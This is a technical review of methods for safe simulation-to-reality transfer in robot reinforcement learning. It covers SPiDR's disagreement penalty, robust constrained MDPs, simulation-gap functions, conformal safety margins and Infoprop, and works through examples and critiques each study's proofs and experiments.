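where p_* and p_ξ are the distributions of the next state in reality and in the simulator. Two quantities limit the size of the bracket. The Wasserstein distance, D_W, is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If each distribution is a single state, it is simply the distance between the two states. The Lipschitz constant, L, is a cap on how steeply V can change, so that two states a distance x apart differ in future cost by at most Lx. The bracket is then at most L times D_W. Adding up the steps and averaging over the randomized simulators gives the bound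 that As and colleagues prove:

$$C_*(\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\Big[\,C_\xi(\pi)+\gamma L\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D_W(p_\xi,p_*)(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The sum uses the states and actions the policy visits in simulation, so finding where the gap matters doesn't require running the policy on the robot. The size of the gap at those states must be determined separately.

For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the simulated cost is 0.6 and L is 2. If the simulator's next state is off by 0.001 at every step, the second term is 0.99 × 2 × 0.001 × 100, or about 0.2, so the real cost is at most 0.8. If the error is 0.005, the bound rises to about 1.6, which is too high to guarantee that the real cost stays within a budget of 1. The real cost might still be below 1, because the bound is for the worst case, in which every error pushes the robot towards danger.

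### The penalty and the algorithm

Both terms of the bound are sums over steps, so a trainer can merge them by charging for the gap at each step:

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma L\,\max_{\xi}D_W(p_\xi,p_*)(s,a)$$

If the total of this penalized cost stays within the budget, the real cost does too. The penalty in the SPiDR paper also includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ). The derivation doesn't need that factor when costs are summed over a run, as they are here, so the paper's version is more cautious than necessary.

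The trouble is that L and D_W both depend on the real system. SPiDR therefore replaces the whole penalty with λv(s, a), where v measures how much randomized simulators disagree about the next state:

$$v(s,a)=\sum_{j}\mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big)$$

The n simulators, each with its own randomly drawn parameters, start from the same state, apply the same action and return one next state each. The formula computes the variance of each state component, such as one joint's speed, across these next states and adds up the variances. The engineer sets the weight λ, which is unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier also written as λ.

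The algorithm changes ordinary domain randomization in one place. The program draws a batch of simulators and runs the current policy in all of them in parallel. At each step it

1. picks an action and computes the next state, reward and cost in the simulator that drives the run;
2. computes one next state in each of the n ensemble members, from the same state and action;
3. calculates v from those n states and records c + λv as the cost;
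4. continues the run from the driving simulator's next state and discards the ensemble's.

Any method for solving a constrained Markov decision process can then use the recorded runs. As and colleagues mostly used CRPO, which has no multiplier. CRPO estimates the policy's cost before each update. If the estimate is over budget, the update is made to reduce cost; otherwise, it is made to raise reward.

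Unlike the learned ensembles that Frauenknecht and colleagues describe, this ensemble is made up of physics simulators, so its members' disagreement doesn't shrink as the program collects more simulated data. The disagreement depends on how sensitive the next state is to the parameters the engineer chose to vary and how widely the engineer varied them.

### Proved and assumed

By the safety theorem, if the penalty at every state and action is at least as large as the true gap term, and some policy meets the penalized budget, then the policy that training returns meets the real budget. The guarantee, like the budget, applies to the expected cost, and it assumes that the solver finds a policy within the penalized budget.

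Almost everything that could go wrong involves the first condition. Among other things, it requires V to have a finite Lipschitz constant L. In the walking experiment described below, the cost jumps from 0 to 1 when a joint crosses a threshold, so the future cost will generally jump there too, and strictly speaking no finite L exists.

The other assumptions concern v. As and colleagues offer a second theorem as theoretical intuition for using it. With high probability,

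$$\max_\xi D_W(p_\xi,p_*)\;\le\; C_1 v+C_2\,\varepsilon+\sqrt{C_3/n}+C_4/n$$

The last two terms shrink as the ensemble grows, but the term with ε does not. It comes from assuming that the real dynamics are close to the mixture of all the randomized simulators, with ε as the largest allowed Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. This divergence is infinite if the real system can reach a next state that none of the simulators produces. For example, a robot whose foot slides further on wet tile than on any simulated floor would break the assumption. The constants also depend on the number of states, but a robot's joint angles vary continuously.

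D_W and v also scale differently, because D_W is a distance and v is a squared distance. When all the errors halve, the true gap halves but v falls to a quarter, so a penalty based on v shrinks too quickly where the simulators nearly agree. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the simulated next states always have some minimum average spread. The constant C₁ is 2 divided by that minimum, so a minimum spread of 0.01 makes it 200. The same assumption keeps v above zero, so a large enough λ can also absorb the ε term. A suitable λ therefore exists if the assumptions hold, but calculating it requires the distance between simulator and reality, which is unknown. A λ large enough to satisfy the theorem may also leave no policy within the budget.

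### A three-state example

SPiDR uses a decision problem with three states, 0, 1 and 2, to show how ordinary domain randomization fails. The system starts in state 0, takes one action, moves to state 1 or state 2, and stays there forever. Every step in state 1 earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, while the other two states earn and cost nothing. Every simulator gives the same transition probabilities, but the real system is slightly more likely to reach state 1. The numbers below use a gap of ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9.

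| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of state 1 in simulation | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Chance of state 1 in reality | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Simulated cost | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Real cost | 6.3 | 5.4 |

Each cost is the probability of reaching state 1 multiplied by 9, the discounted total of one unit per step from the second step onwards. Domain randomization picks action 1 because it earns more and its simulated cost is just within the budget of 5.4. However, the real cost of action 1 is 6.3, and only action 2 is safe in reality. The simulators are all identical, so averaging over them did not cause this failure.

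As and colleagues do not apply their penalty to this example, so the arithmetic below is not theirs. The future cost is 10 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and the states are one unit apart, so L is 10. The simulators put 0.1 too little probability on state 1, so D_W is 0.1 for both actions. When the true gap is known, as it is here, the exact penalty, γLD_W, is 0.9. It raises the cost of action 1 to 6.3 and that of action 2 to 5.4, which are their real costs, and training would pick action 2.

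The result is much more fragile when v replaces the true gap. The next state is 1 with probability p and 2 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). This gives v = 0.24 for the dangerous action and v = 0.25 for the safe one. The safe action is slightly more uncertain, so v doesn't identify the dangerous one.

The penalty can still help by using up the budget. The penalized costs are 5.4 + 0.24λ for action 1, the dangerous one, and 4.5 + 0.25λ for action 2, the safe one. At λ = 3.6, action 2 costs exactly the budget of 5.4 and action 1 costs 6.26, so training has to pick action 2. With a smaller λ, the budget leaves room to pick action 1 at random some of the time, and the best policy does so because action 1 has the higher reward. At λ = 3, it picks action 1 about 17% of the time and its real cost is 5.56. With any λ above 3.6, no policy fits the budget, which leaves λ = 3.6 as the only value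 that gives a safe and feasible solution.

Even that value doesn't satisfy the theorem, because the penalty on action 1 is 0.864 and the true gap term is 0.9. Covering the gap for both actions would take a λ of 3.75, which puts the safe action over budget. The example is extreme because its budget equals the safe action's real cost. If the budget were 5.6, any λ between about 3.63 and 4.4 would give a safe and feasible policy.

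### Randomness, ignorance and shared errors

The example goes wrong for v because all of its variance is aleatoric. In general, the variance across randomized simulators has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s')=\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\mathrm{Var}(s'\mid\xi)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_\xi\big(\mathbb{E}[s'\mid\xi]\big)$$

The first part is the randomness inside each simulator, and the second is the difference between simulators, which reflects uncertainty about the parameters. SPiDR draws one next state from each simulator, so it measures only the sum of the two. In the three-state example, the second part is zero.

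This often matters less for robots, because a physics simulator without added noise returns the same next state every time, so the first part is zero and only the disagreement remains. But if the simulator adds random pushes or uneven ground, v rises wherever those have a large effect. The simulated cost already includes any violations that this randomness causes, so the penalty counts it a second time and may make the robot avoid gravel that it could cross safely.

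The choice of units also affects v. A spread of 1 radian per second in a joint's speed adds 1 to v, while a spread of 0.1 radians in its angle adds 0.01, even if the safety limit is on the angle.

Errors that all the simulators share are a more basic limitation, as they are for learned ensembles. If no simulator models a film of water, v can be low on wet tile, and a larger ensemble only gives a more precise estimate of the same low value.

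How much this matters depends on whether the shared errors occur in the same places as the disagreements. As and colleagues examined this with sim-to-sim tests on six tasks, using a test simulator that differed from the training simulators in ways they did not differ from each other. For a four-legged robot, for instance, they changed the friction and the torso density, which had both been fixed during training. For a race car, the test simulator included tyre forces, which the simple steering model in all the training simulators left out. Policies trained with SPiDR met the limit on all six tasks, whereas plain domain randomization produced policies that broke it every time. On every task the average penalty was at least about as large as the measured difference between test cost and training cost, though for a humanoid the two were nearly equal.

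This is reasonable evidence that v can stand in for errors outside the randomized parameters. A likely explanation is that a car near the edge of its grip, or a robot about to tip over, is sensitive to almost everything, so varying one parameter also shows where an error in another would do damage. In a pole-balancing task, As and colleagues found that v was highest near the upright position, where small differences grow quickly, and that it generally increased with the size of the action. Wet tile could be a harder case, because a robot standing still on it looks exactly like one standing on rubber until its foot begins to slide.

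### Tests on a race car and a walking robot

As and colleagues then tested the method on two robots. The first was a remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving a marked area. The safety cost of a collision was proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so it rose with speed. The second was the four-legged Unitree Go1, which had to follow commands to walk and turn. Its safety cost was 1 at every step in which any joint came too close to its limit, because extreme joint angles can make the legs hit each other and damage the robot.

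They trained policies with five random seeds and ran five trials on the car and ten on the Go1. In the Go1 trials, every policy received the same sequences of commands. The SPiDR policies met the safety limit on both machines. Policies trained with plain domain randomization met it in simulation but far exceeded it on hardware. Five or ten trials are enough to show that the average cost is far over the limit, but too few to reveal a rare failure.

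The penalty did not noticeably reduce performance. On the Go1, the reward fell by a similar amount from simulation to reality with both methods. On the car, SPiDR got a higher reward because the other policies drove faster and often overshot the goal. The pattern was the same when As and colleagues repeated the Go1 experiment with a different learning algorithm (PPO) and a Lagrangian solver, so the result doesn't depend on one particular way of training.

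As and colleagues also compared SPiDR with RAMU, a robust method that trains in a single simulator. RAMU allows for model errors by estimating future reward and cost with risk measures that give bad outcomes extra weight. At its default settings, it followed the commands in 12% of the Go1 trials and fell in the rest, whereas the SPiDR policies completed every trial. This is weak evidence about the two ways of handling uncertainty, because RAMU trained without domain randomization. As and colleagues think this is the main reason it failed, and suggest combining the two. In the sim-to-sim tests, RAMU did about as well as SPiDR on the four locomotion and balancing tasks, but much worse on the race car.

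In three simulated tasks with ensembles of 1 to 128 members, the policies stayed within budget whenever the ensemble had at least eight, and up to 32 members added little to the training time. With a single member, v is always zero and the method reduces to domain randomization. If the next states are normally distributed, a variance estimated from eight members has a standard error of about 53% of the true variance. But the budget applies to a sum over many steps, so much of that noise averages out.

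### Disagreement or general caution?

These results show that the penalty made the policies safer. It is less clear whether the penalty had to be based on an uncertainty estimate, since penalizing anything risky would presumably have helped.

As and colleagues tested the simplest form of caution, training the race car with plain domain randomization and a tighter budget in simulation. Tightening the budget is equivalent to adding the same amount to the safety cost at every step, wherever the robot goes. With a discount factor of 0.99, adding 0.005 per step has the same effect as lowering the budget by 0.5. Simulated budgets of 7.5 and zero both reduced the cost on the real car, but neither brought it within the limit.

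This supports adding more to the safety cost in some states than in others. However, the zero-budget run failed at least partly because the solver never found a policy that met the budget even in simulation, a known difficulty with zero budgets. The comparison also covers only two settings on one machine. Widening the randomization didn't work any better. When As and colleagues extended the range of a throttle parameter in the simulated race car from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, the policies still broke the limit in the test simulator.

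A more demanding comparison would use a penalty that varies from state to state but contains no information about the simulators' disagreement, such as a penalty on speed. Since v tends to grow with larger actions, and the SPiDR cars drove more slowly, a speed penalty might have achieved a similar result. If it did, the ensemble would add little to what an engineer probably already knew, that speed is dangerous. If SPiDR did better at the same average speed, that would be good evidence that the disagreement estimate itself is useful. As and colleagues did not run this experiment.

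### Choosing the penalty weight

In theory, λ must be large enough to cover a gap that nobody has measured, so in practice someone has to choose it. In an appendix, As and colleagues describe how they do this. They first record v during training to find its rough size, then pick λ so that the penalty is about as large as the cost of a violation. For example, if v is typically 0.02 and a violation has a cost of 1, λ should be around 50. They start with the largest value in the range, run the policy on the real system, and reduce λ until the real cost comes close to the budget. On the car, they tested 45, 55, 60 and 65, and found that 45 stayed within the budget and performed well.

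SPiDR argues that this still counts as zero-shot safety, because the first policy deployed is the most cautious and the real data are used only to improve its performance. That is fair if the first λ is large enough, which depends on how good the engineer initially believes the simulator is. However, the final policy's safety margin is set using measurements on the real machine.

Tuning λ to the budget, the last step of the procedure, also brings back the problem the penalty was meant to solve, with the test floor in place of the simulator. If the tests take place on rubber, the engineer lowers λ until the robot has almost no margin left there, which removes any extra margin that might have protected it on wet tile.

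Later comparisons suggest that the right penalty value varies between systems. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) found that SPiDR stayed safe in three simulated benchmarks but earned less reward than their own method. They also note that SPiDR's penalty had to be tuned for each target environment.

An automatic rule could adjust λ the way training adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, but using the cost measured on the real system instead of in simulation. This removes the hand tuning but requires training a new policy after each change. If λ starts too low, the first few policies will break the limit. Like the manual procedure, the rule fits the penalty to the conditions the robot has met so far.

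### Guarding against the worst case

A more direct way to handle an uncertain model is to require safety under all the dynamics that the engineer considers possible. This is the *robust* constrained Markov decision process:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{p\in U}J_p(\pi)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \max_{p\in U}C_p(\pi)\le d$$

where U is the uncertainty set, the collection of dynamics to guard against. A policy that meets the budget on average but overspends on a slick floor fails this test. The drawback is computational. The dynamics that minimize reward are usually different from those that maximize cost, and training has to search for both while the policy changes. Some methods train a second policy, an adversary, to find them. As and colleagues designed SPiDR partly to avoid this search, as it leaves the existing training program almost unchanged.

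The robust version protects against errors shared by all the simulators only if the engineer includes in U dynamics that no simulator produced, just as SPiDR protects against them only if λ is large enough. In the three-state example, if U contains only the simulators, the worst case is the same as the average and the robust policy still picks the dangerous action. It picks the safe action once U allows the probabilities of the first transition to be off by up to 0.1.

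*Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) assumes that the uncertainty set is unknown during training. It disturbs the policy's actions instead, on the grounds that a change in mass or friction affects a robot much as an unwanted push would. In one version, the robot executes a blend of its chosen action and random noise, with weight α on the noise. In another, the noise comes from an adversary that tries to maximize cost. Neither version estimates uncertainty, and the disturbance has the same strength everywhere.

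The policy trained this way is a *guide*, which learns to move around safely without a particular task. It later supervises a *student* that learns the real task in the target environment. The student acts until it incurs its first cost, then the guide takes over.

Zubia and colleagues prove that a guide that is safe under all dynamics within some distance δ of the training simulator is safe in every target environment in the uncertainty set. This is nearly true by definition, since the proof chooses a δ large enough to include all of those environments. The theorem does not show how much noise produces a given δ, and they say this relationship is known only in special cases. They therefore measured the effect of the noise by running each guide with 64 combinations of mass and friction, from half to one and a half times the training values. The table shows the expected cost under the worst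 combination for guides trained with random noise.

| Noise weight α | Task 1 (limit 5) | Task 2 (limit 8) | Task 3 (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 805.1 | 862.6 | 536.9 |
| 0.06 | 843.2 | 353.3 | 635.0 |
| 0.12 | 873.5 | 842.8 | 89.7 |
| 0.17 | 780.8 | 692.8 | 725.0 |
| 0.23 | 2.3 | 91.3 | 286.2 |
| 0.29 | 3.2 | 95.7 | 859.0 |
| 0.35 | 134.5 | 271.6 | 833.6 |

Some of the improvements are very large, but only two guides in the table kept the worst case within the limit, both in the easiest task. More noise did not reliably help. Zubia and colleagues warn that the figures come from a single batch of guides, so they don't show which noise weight is best.

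The guides did better as supervisors. Zubia and colleagues used the α = 0.29 guide from the second task to train a student under the most difficult dynamics, a heavy robot with low friction. The student trained with almost no excess cost from the first epoch. A guide trained without noise did not achieve this. Another guide was very safe on its own but supervised poorly in the worst cases. All of these experiments used simulated environments, including the "target" ones.

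### Adapting the caution after deployment

SPiDR fixes how cautious the policy is before the robot moves, so the policy is just as cautious after an hour of uneventful walking. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) start with a cautious policy and relax it as real data come in.

The method trains an encoder network across many randomized simulators. The encoder summarizes a set of recent transitions as a short list of numbers, z, that describes the kind of environment the robot seems to be in. The policy receives z along with the state, so it can act differently on a slippery floor than on a rough one. Two other networks predict the full distributions of future reward and future cost, whereas most methods predict only the averages.

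After deployment, the encoder estimates z from N real transitions. If e(N) is the expected error of that estimate, Han and Feng show that a policy which treats good and bad outcomes equally satisfies

$$C_*(\pi)\le d+L\,e(N)$$

with L now limiting how fast the cost changes with z. To cancel the extra term, the robot initially judges actions by the upper part of the predicted cost distribution. With a setting of 0.8, for example, it would consider only the worst 20% of outcomes. As N grows, the estimate of z improves and the setting comes down. In one of their tasks, it settled at about 0.25. When they removed this mechanism and let the policy start with average costs, it went over the limit until it had collected enough data.

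They compared this with SPiDR in two simulated tasks, with 64 new environments and ten seeds for each. In a navigation task with a cost limit of 10, their method had a cost of 8.9 and SPiDR 11.2. In a driving task with a limit of 20, the costs were 16.8 and 18.5. Their method also earned more reward in both tasks, although in the driving task the difference in reward was much smaller than the spread between runs. SPiDR exceeded the limit in the navigation task, but it met the limit when As and colleagues tested it on a version of the same task. The two studies changed the dynamics in different ways, and the result may also partly reflect the choice of λ.

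The uncertainty estimate has a clearer role here than in SPiDR because it responds to data from the system the robot is running on. But Han and Feng use simulations to derive the relation between N, the error in z and the necessary caution, and they assume that the real environment lies within the range of the randomized ones. The method could therefore reduce caution too quickly in an environment the simulators don't cover, just as an interval calibrated on rendered images can be too narrow for photographs. The method also assumes that the environment stays the same after deployment. Han and Feng leave sudden changes, such as dry pavement giving way to ice, to future work. A robot whose caution had been reduced over a long walk on rubber would be least cautious when it reached the wet tile.

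## Simulation-gap functions: measuring the simulator's error and designing for it

SPiDR measures how much simulators disagree with each other, not a simulator's error. If engineers knew how large the error could be for every state and action, they could use standard control-engineering methods to find a controller that tolerates it. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) calculate a bound of this kind in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, though not for the gap between a simulator and a robot.

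### The two systems

One of the two systems they compare is a nominal model, a few equations that an engineer writes down, such as those for a wheeled robot that moves exactly as commanded. For each state x and action u, it gives a single next state f(x, u). The other is a detailed physics simulator with random noise. The simulation-gap function γ(x, u), which has nothing to do with the discount factor, bounds the difference between the nominal next state and the simulator's average next state, separately for each component i of the state:

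$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_w \hat f_i(x,u,w)-f_i(x,u)\,\big|\le\gamma_i(x,u)$$

Here f̂ is the simulator and w is its noise. The definition doesn't involve a real machine. Sangeerth and colleagues assume the simulator is close to reality and leave measuring the gap with real data to future work.

### From samples to a bound everywhere

The program picks sample states so that every state is within a distance ε of a sample. At each sample, it tries every action from a finite list, runs many one-step simulations, and averages the results. It then fits a simple function g, such as a polynomial, that lies above the measured error at every sample and has the lowest possible maximum.

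Between the samples, the bound relies on Lipschitz constants, which cap how steeply a function can change. Suppose ε is 0.01 and g is 0.003 at some state between samples. If the error and g together can change by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, the error at that state is at most 0.003 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.008. The full bound is

$$\gamma_i(x,u)=g_i(x,u)+L_i\,\varepsilon+\delta_i$$

where L combines the Lipschitz constants and δ is an allowance for estimating an average from a limited number of runs.

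The method's weak point is L, which Sangeerth and colleagues estimate from a finite set of data. The estimate can miss a jump in the error between samples. A foot that changes from gripping to sliding produces such a jump, so the method suits smooth systems much better than walking robots.

### Designing a controller with the gap included

The engineer now treats the simulator as the nominal model plus an unknown disturbance no larger than γ:

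$$x^{+}\in f(x,u)+[-\gamma(x,u),\,\gamma(x,u)]$$

A controller that is safe for every next state in this range is also safe for the simulator's average next state, because the range includes it. For example, suppose a robot is 5 centimetres from a wall and γ is 2 centimetres. The controller may command a move of 2 centimetres towards the wall, because the robot will move at most 4 centimetres, but it may not command a move of 4 centimetres, because the error could take the robot into the wall.

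Sangeerth and colleagues automate this with *symbolic control*, which divides the state space into small cells. To keep a system within limits, the software lists the cells that each action could lead to, allowing for γ. It discards any cell from which every action might lead somewhere unsafe, then repeats the check until there are no more cells to discard.

The guarantee applies to averages, so noise can still push an individual run into an obstacle that the average path avoids. If the system is nonlinear, extending the guarantee even to the average path requires a further argument, because each step starts from a noisy state rather than the average one.

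### What the confidence level covers

In the main experiment, Sangeerth and colleagues report a confidence of 95.95%. This is meant to be the probability that γ really does bound the error in the simulator's average, which is different from the probability that a run is safe. It comes from Chebyshev's inequality. If M is a cap on the variance of the noise, the average of n runs misses the true mean by more than δ with a probability of at most M/(nδ²). With M = 0.007, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, that is 0.28%. Adding up this failure probability and similar ones over the three components of the state gives 4.05%. (They print δ as 0.01 for two of the components, but 0.05 matches both the stated confidence and the size of γ.)

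Their proof applies Chebyshev's inequality to one state-action pair at a time. To cover the whole grid, they would have to add up the failure probabilities of all the pairs, and at 0.28% each the total passes 100% after 358 pairs. This is probably more of a gap in the proof than a practical danger, because the inequality is very cautious and an error of 0.05 is about 19 standard errors of the average.

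### The case studies

None of the case studies used hardware. In the main one, a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot had to reach a target among obstacles in a square area 4 metres wide, in the simulator Gazebo. Sangeerth and colleagues first used a controller based on their earlier method, which treats the simulator as noise-free (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2024, *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*). It hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting position. With the new γ, the robot never collided in 1,000 runs from the same position. If the runs are independent, the collision rate from that position in Gazebo is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

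This result is better than the theory guarantees, since the theory covers only the average. The likely reason is that γ is very large, at about 0.112 metres per step for each position coordinate. Roughly 0.1 metres of that is the allowance for estimating averages. With more runs per sample, this allowance could shrink, removing most of the margin even though the noise would be just as strong. The experiment also didn't test the old γ scaled up to the same size, so it doesn't show that modelling the noise was better than adding a margin.

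The size of γ is also hard to reconcile with a worst-case guarantee. A step lasts 0.01 seconds and the robot's top speed is 1 metre per second, so it can move at most 0.01 metres per step, but γ allows errors of 0.112 metres. If errors that large could occur at every step, they could push the robot into an obstacle whatever the controller did, so no controller could have a worst-case guarantee. Sangeerth and colleagues leave out the details of how the software found a controller with such a guarantee.

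Their second system was a simulated pendulum that had to stay between 0 and 0.2 radians and within a speed limit. The controller based on the noise-free method broke the speed limit in the simulator. The new controller kept the average of 1,000 runs within both limits, with a stated confidence of 93.8%. Here too, γ allows an error per step larger than the pendulum's movement, about 0.012 radians compared with at most 0.0025 radians at its top permitted speed.

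The 2024 method had already improved on using the nominal model alone. On a similar pendulum without noise, a controller designed on the nominal model left the permitted range in the simulator, while one designed with γ stayed inside. However, the controller designed with γ guaranteed safety from a smaller set of starting states.

### The cost of a grid

A finer grid gives a tighter bound. When Sangeerth and colleagues reduced ε from 0.011 to 0.0022 in the 2024 pendulum study, the largest gap in speed fell from 0.203 to 0.056. The finer grid needed about 25 times as many sample states in two dimensions, and data collection and fitting took 1.9 hours.

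The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ten grid points per axis give 10,000 points in four dimensions and a trillion in twelve. Twelve dimensions cover only the joint angles of a four-legged robot, not their speeds. At a million simulator steps per second, simulating one step from each of a trillion points would take 11.6 days. Repeating a single action 1,000 times at each point to average out the noise would take about 32 years.

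A grid with ten points per axis is also coarser in twelve dimensions than in four. If each axis has length 1, the centre of a grid cell is 0.1 from the cell's corners in four dimensions and 0.17 in twelve, so the term Lε grows.

Covering even the TurtleBot's three-dimensional state space with ε = 0.017 takes at least 4.9 million samples. With 441 actions and 1,000 repeats, that makes over two trillion simulator steps, far too many for the 8.7 hours that Sangeerth and colleagues report for data collection. The robot moves the same way anywhere on an open floor, so they may have sampled only its heading, but they don't describe such a shortcut.

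*Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) replaces the polynomial with a neural network, which can fit a more complicated error. It still uses a grid, which now covers the actions too. For a simulated robot with two position coordinates, the procedure took about 1.5 days. The network's Lipschitz constant of 10 added about 0.17 metres to the bound, more than the largest fitted gap of 0.11 metres.

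### Bounding the error along trajectories

Conformal prediction avoids the grid by measuring the error only along the trajectories that a system follows. Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, start with a model f̂ of how fast each component of the state changes, learned from data. They run the true system many times and give each run a single score, the largest model error at any moment:

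$$S=\sup_{t\in[0,T]}\big\lVert f(x_t,u_t)-\hat f(x_t,u_t)\big\rVert$$

The usual conformal rule turns these scores into a threshold q. The error in a new run stays below q throughout with the chosen probability. The number of runs needed depends on the miss rate, not the number of dimensions, and 19 are enough for a miss rate of 5%.

The method assumes exchangeability, so it does not need a Lipschitz constant to bound how steeply the error can change. As with other conformal margins, building q into the controller can break exchangeability. The calibration runs also have to come from the true system. Hsu and Tsukamoto assume that the system's rate of change is available without noise, which is easy in a simulation but not on a robot.

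The threshold then tightens a safety condition. A *barrier function* h(x) is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. A controller keeps the system safe if h never falls faster than κh, where κ is a chosen rate, because h then has to fall more and more slowly as it nears zero. Since the model's error can make h fall faster than predicted by at most the length of h's gradient times q, the tightened condition is

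$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\hat f(x,u)-\lVert\nabla h(x)\rVert\,q\;\ge\;-\kappa\,h(x)$$

In one of their examples, a car follows another that drives at 15 metres per second. To be safe, the distance in metres must be at least the follower's speed in metres per second, so h is the distance minus the speed, and its gradient has length √2. For five-second runs and a 5% miss rate, they obtained a q of 0.102, which makes the margin √2 × 0.102 ≈ 0.144. The rate κ is 2.

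Suppose the follower is 18 metres behind at 17 metres per second, so h is 1. The distance is shrinking by 2 metres per second, and with acceleration a the condition becomes

$$-2-a-0.144\ge-2$$

or a ≤ −0.144. Without the margin, the follower could hold its speed. With it, the follower must brake gently.

A *Lyapunov function* V does the same job for stability. It is zero at a target state and positive elsewhere, and the controller has to make it fall at a rate of at least cV. With the model error included, the condition is

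$$\nabla V(x)\cdot\hat f(x,u)+\lVert\nabla V(x)\rVert\,q\;\le\;-c\,V(x)$$

Near the target, this condition can conflict with the theorem's assumption that the controller changes continuously. If V = x², for example, the predicted motion must be at least q to the left just right of the target and at least q to the right just left of it, so the controller would have to switch abruptly at the target. Hsu and Tsukamoto also have a weaker version that allows small violations of the condition. They calibrate the size of these violations on further runs, and the system may settle near the target instead of exactly on it.

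They tested the method on four simulated systems: a pendulum, the car-following task, a car avoiding an obstacle, and a pole balanced on a cart. The controllers with the margin met their safety or stability conditions, while the same controllers without it failed. None of the tests used hardware or compared q with a fixed margin chosen by hand.

In principle, a gap function improves on a single threshold because it can be small where the model is accurate and large where it is inaccurate. The TurtleBot's γ gains little from this, because its position bounds vary by less than 1% either way across the full range of states and actions.

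### Checking complete runs

Ma and colleagues use conformal intervals to check complete runs instead of imposing a condition at each moment. Their learned model predicts the state after one step, two steps and so on, with an interval around each prediction. If no interval overlaps an unsafe state, the starting state passes. Training favours narrow intervals and safe runs, and gradually increases the number of steps checked.

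They calibrate on 1,000 runs and check 2,000 new starting states. If V of the N starting states pass, the probability of a safe run is at least

$$\Big(\frac{V}{N}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\Big)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)$$

With their settings of α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is only 83% even if all 2,000 pass. The theorem also assumes 90% coverage from every starting state, but conformal prediction provides it only on average over starting states. Average coverage would be enough if they subtracted the miss rate instead of multiplying by 0.9, and the result would barely change.

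Ma and colleagues tested this in seven simulated settings, one of which had 72 dimensions, far too many for a grid. In a pole-balancing task, they verified safety with high probability for at least 50 steps, while none of the five other methods gave a useful guarantee beyond 20. In the drone tasks, some of the other methods did equally well, but mainly because their drones had learned to stay in place. A high verified probability of safety therefore means little unless the policy also does its task.

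### Learning the model on the robot

Engineers can learn a model from the robot's own data instead of measuring a simulator's error. Frauenknecht and colleagues argue for this partly because of the weaknesses of domain randomization. A simulator that is both fast and accurate takes a lot of engineering, and may be impossible to build for tasks with many contacts. Finding randomization ranges that are neither too narrow nor too wide is also tedious. A model learned from real data includes the randomness the robot encountered, so engineers don't have to guess the ranges.

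Training can exploit the learned model's errors, just as it exploits a simulator's. The Infoprop method addresses this by separating the two kinds of uncertainty in an ensemble of networks. Simulations with an ensemble usually pick one network at random for each step, which mixes disagreement between the networks into the simulated noise and makes simulated runs more random than real ones.

Infoprop treats the networks' predictions as noisy measurements of the same quantity. In one dimension, let A be the combined variance that the networks predict for the system's own randomness, D the variance due to disagreement, and m the combined mean. Given a sample z from the ensemble, Infoprop draws the next state from a normal distribution with

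$$\text{mean}=m+K(z-m),\qquad \text{variance}=(1-K)A,\qquad K=\frac{A}{A+D}$$

In the earlier example of five networks predicting a knee speed, A was 0.25, and D was 0.004 on rubber and 2 on tile. On rubber, K is therefore 0.98, and Infoprop barely changes the sample. On tile, K is 0.11, so a sample of 7 around a mean of 5 becomes a distribution centred on 5.2. Over many samples, the simulated speed on tile has a variance of 0.25 instead of 2.25.

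Disagreement therefore has almost no effect on the simulated motion and mainly serves to end the run. Infoprop stops a simulated run when the uncertainty at one step is too high, or when the information lost over all the steps so far passes a limit. SPiDR lets the run continue and penalizes the disagreement. Infoprop gives more realistic runs in familiar conditions, but it assumes that the networks are right on average wherever the uncertainty is low enough for the run to continue. Ending a simulated run also doesn't stop the real robot from entering the same state.

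### Eleven minutes on the Mini Wheelbot

Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Learning to Race in Minutes*, tested Infoprop on the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot that has to balance while it drives. They first collected one minute of data by steering it around a track with a joystick. An approximate model predictive controller turned their commands into motion. A model predictive controller uses a model to plan ahead and keeps revising the plan, and the approximate version imitates this with less computation. The robot then alternated between driving with its latest policy and sending the data to a computing cluster, which updated the model and trained the next policy.

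The robot completed its first lap after six minutes of real driving and reached its best performance after eleven. It averaged 0.5 metres per second, compared with 0.15 for the joystick-driven controller. It learned to take fast corners in controlled slides, which Subhasish and colleagues say are hard to capture in a purely physics-based simulator.

This is the only hardware result among the methods in this section. It is impressive evidence of fast learning but weaker evidence about model predictive control, because the comparison was with a person steering a controller not designed for racing. Subhasish and colleagues also describe only one training run and did not train a policy with domain randomization on the same task, so the experiment doesn't show that learning on the robot works better than learning in simulation.

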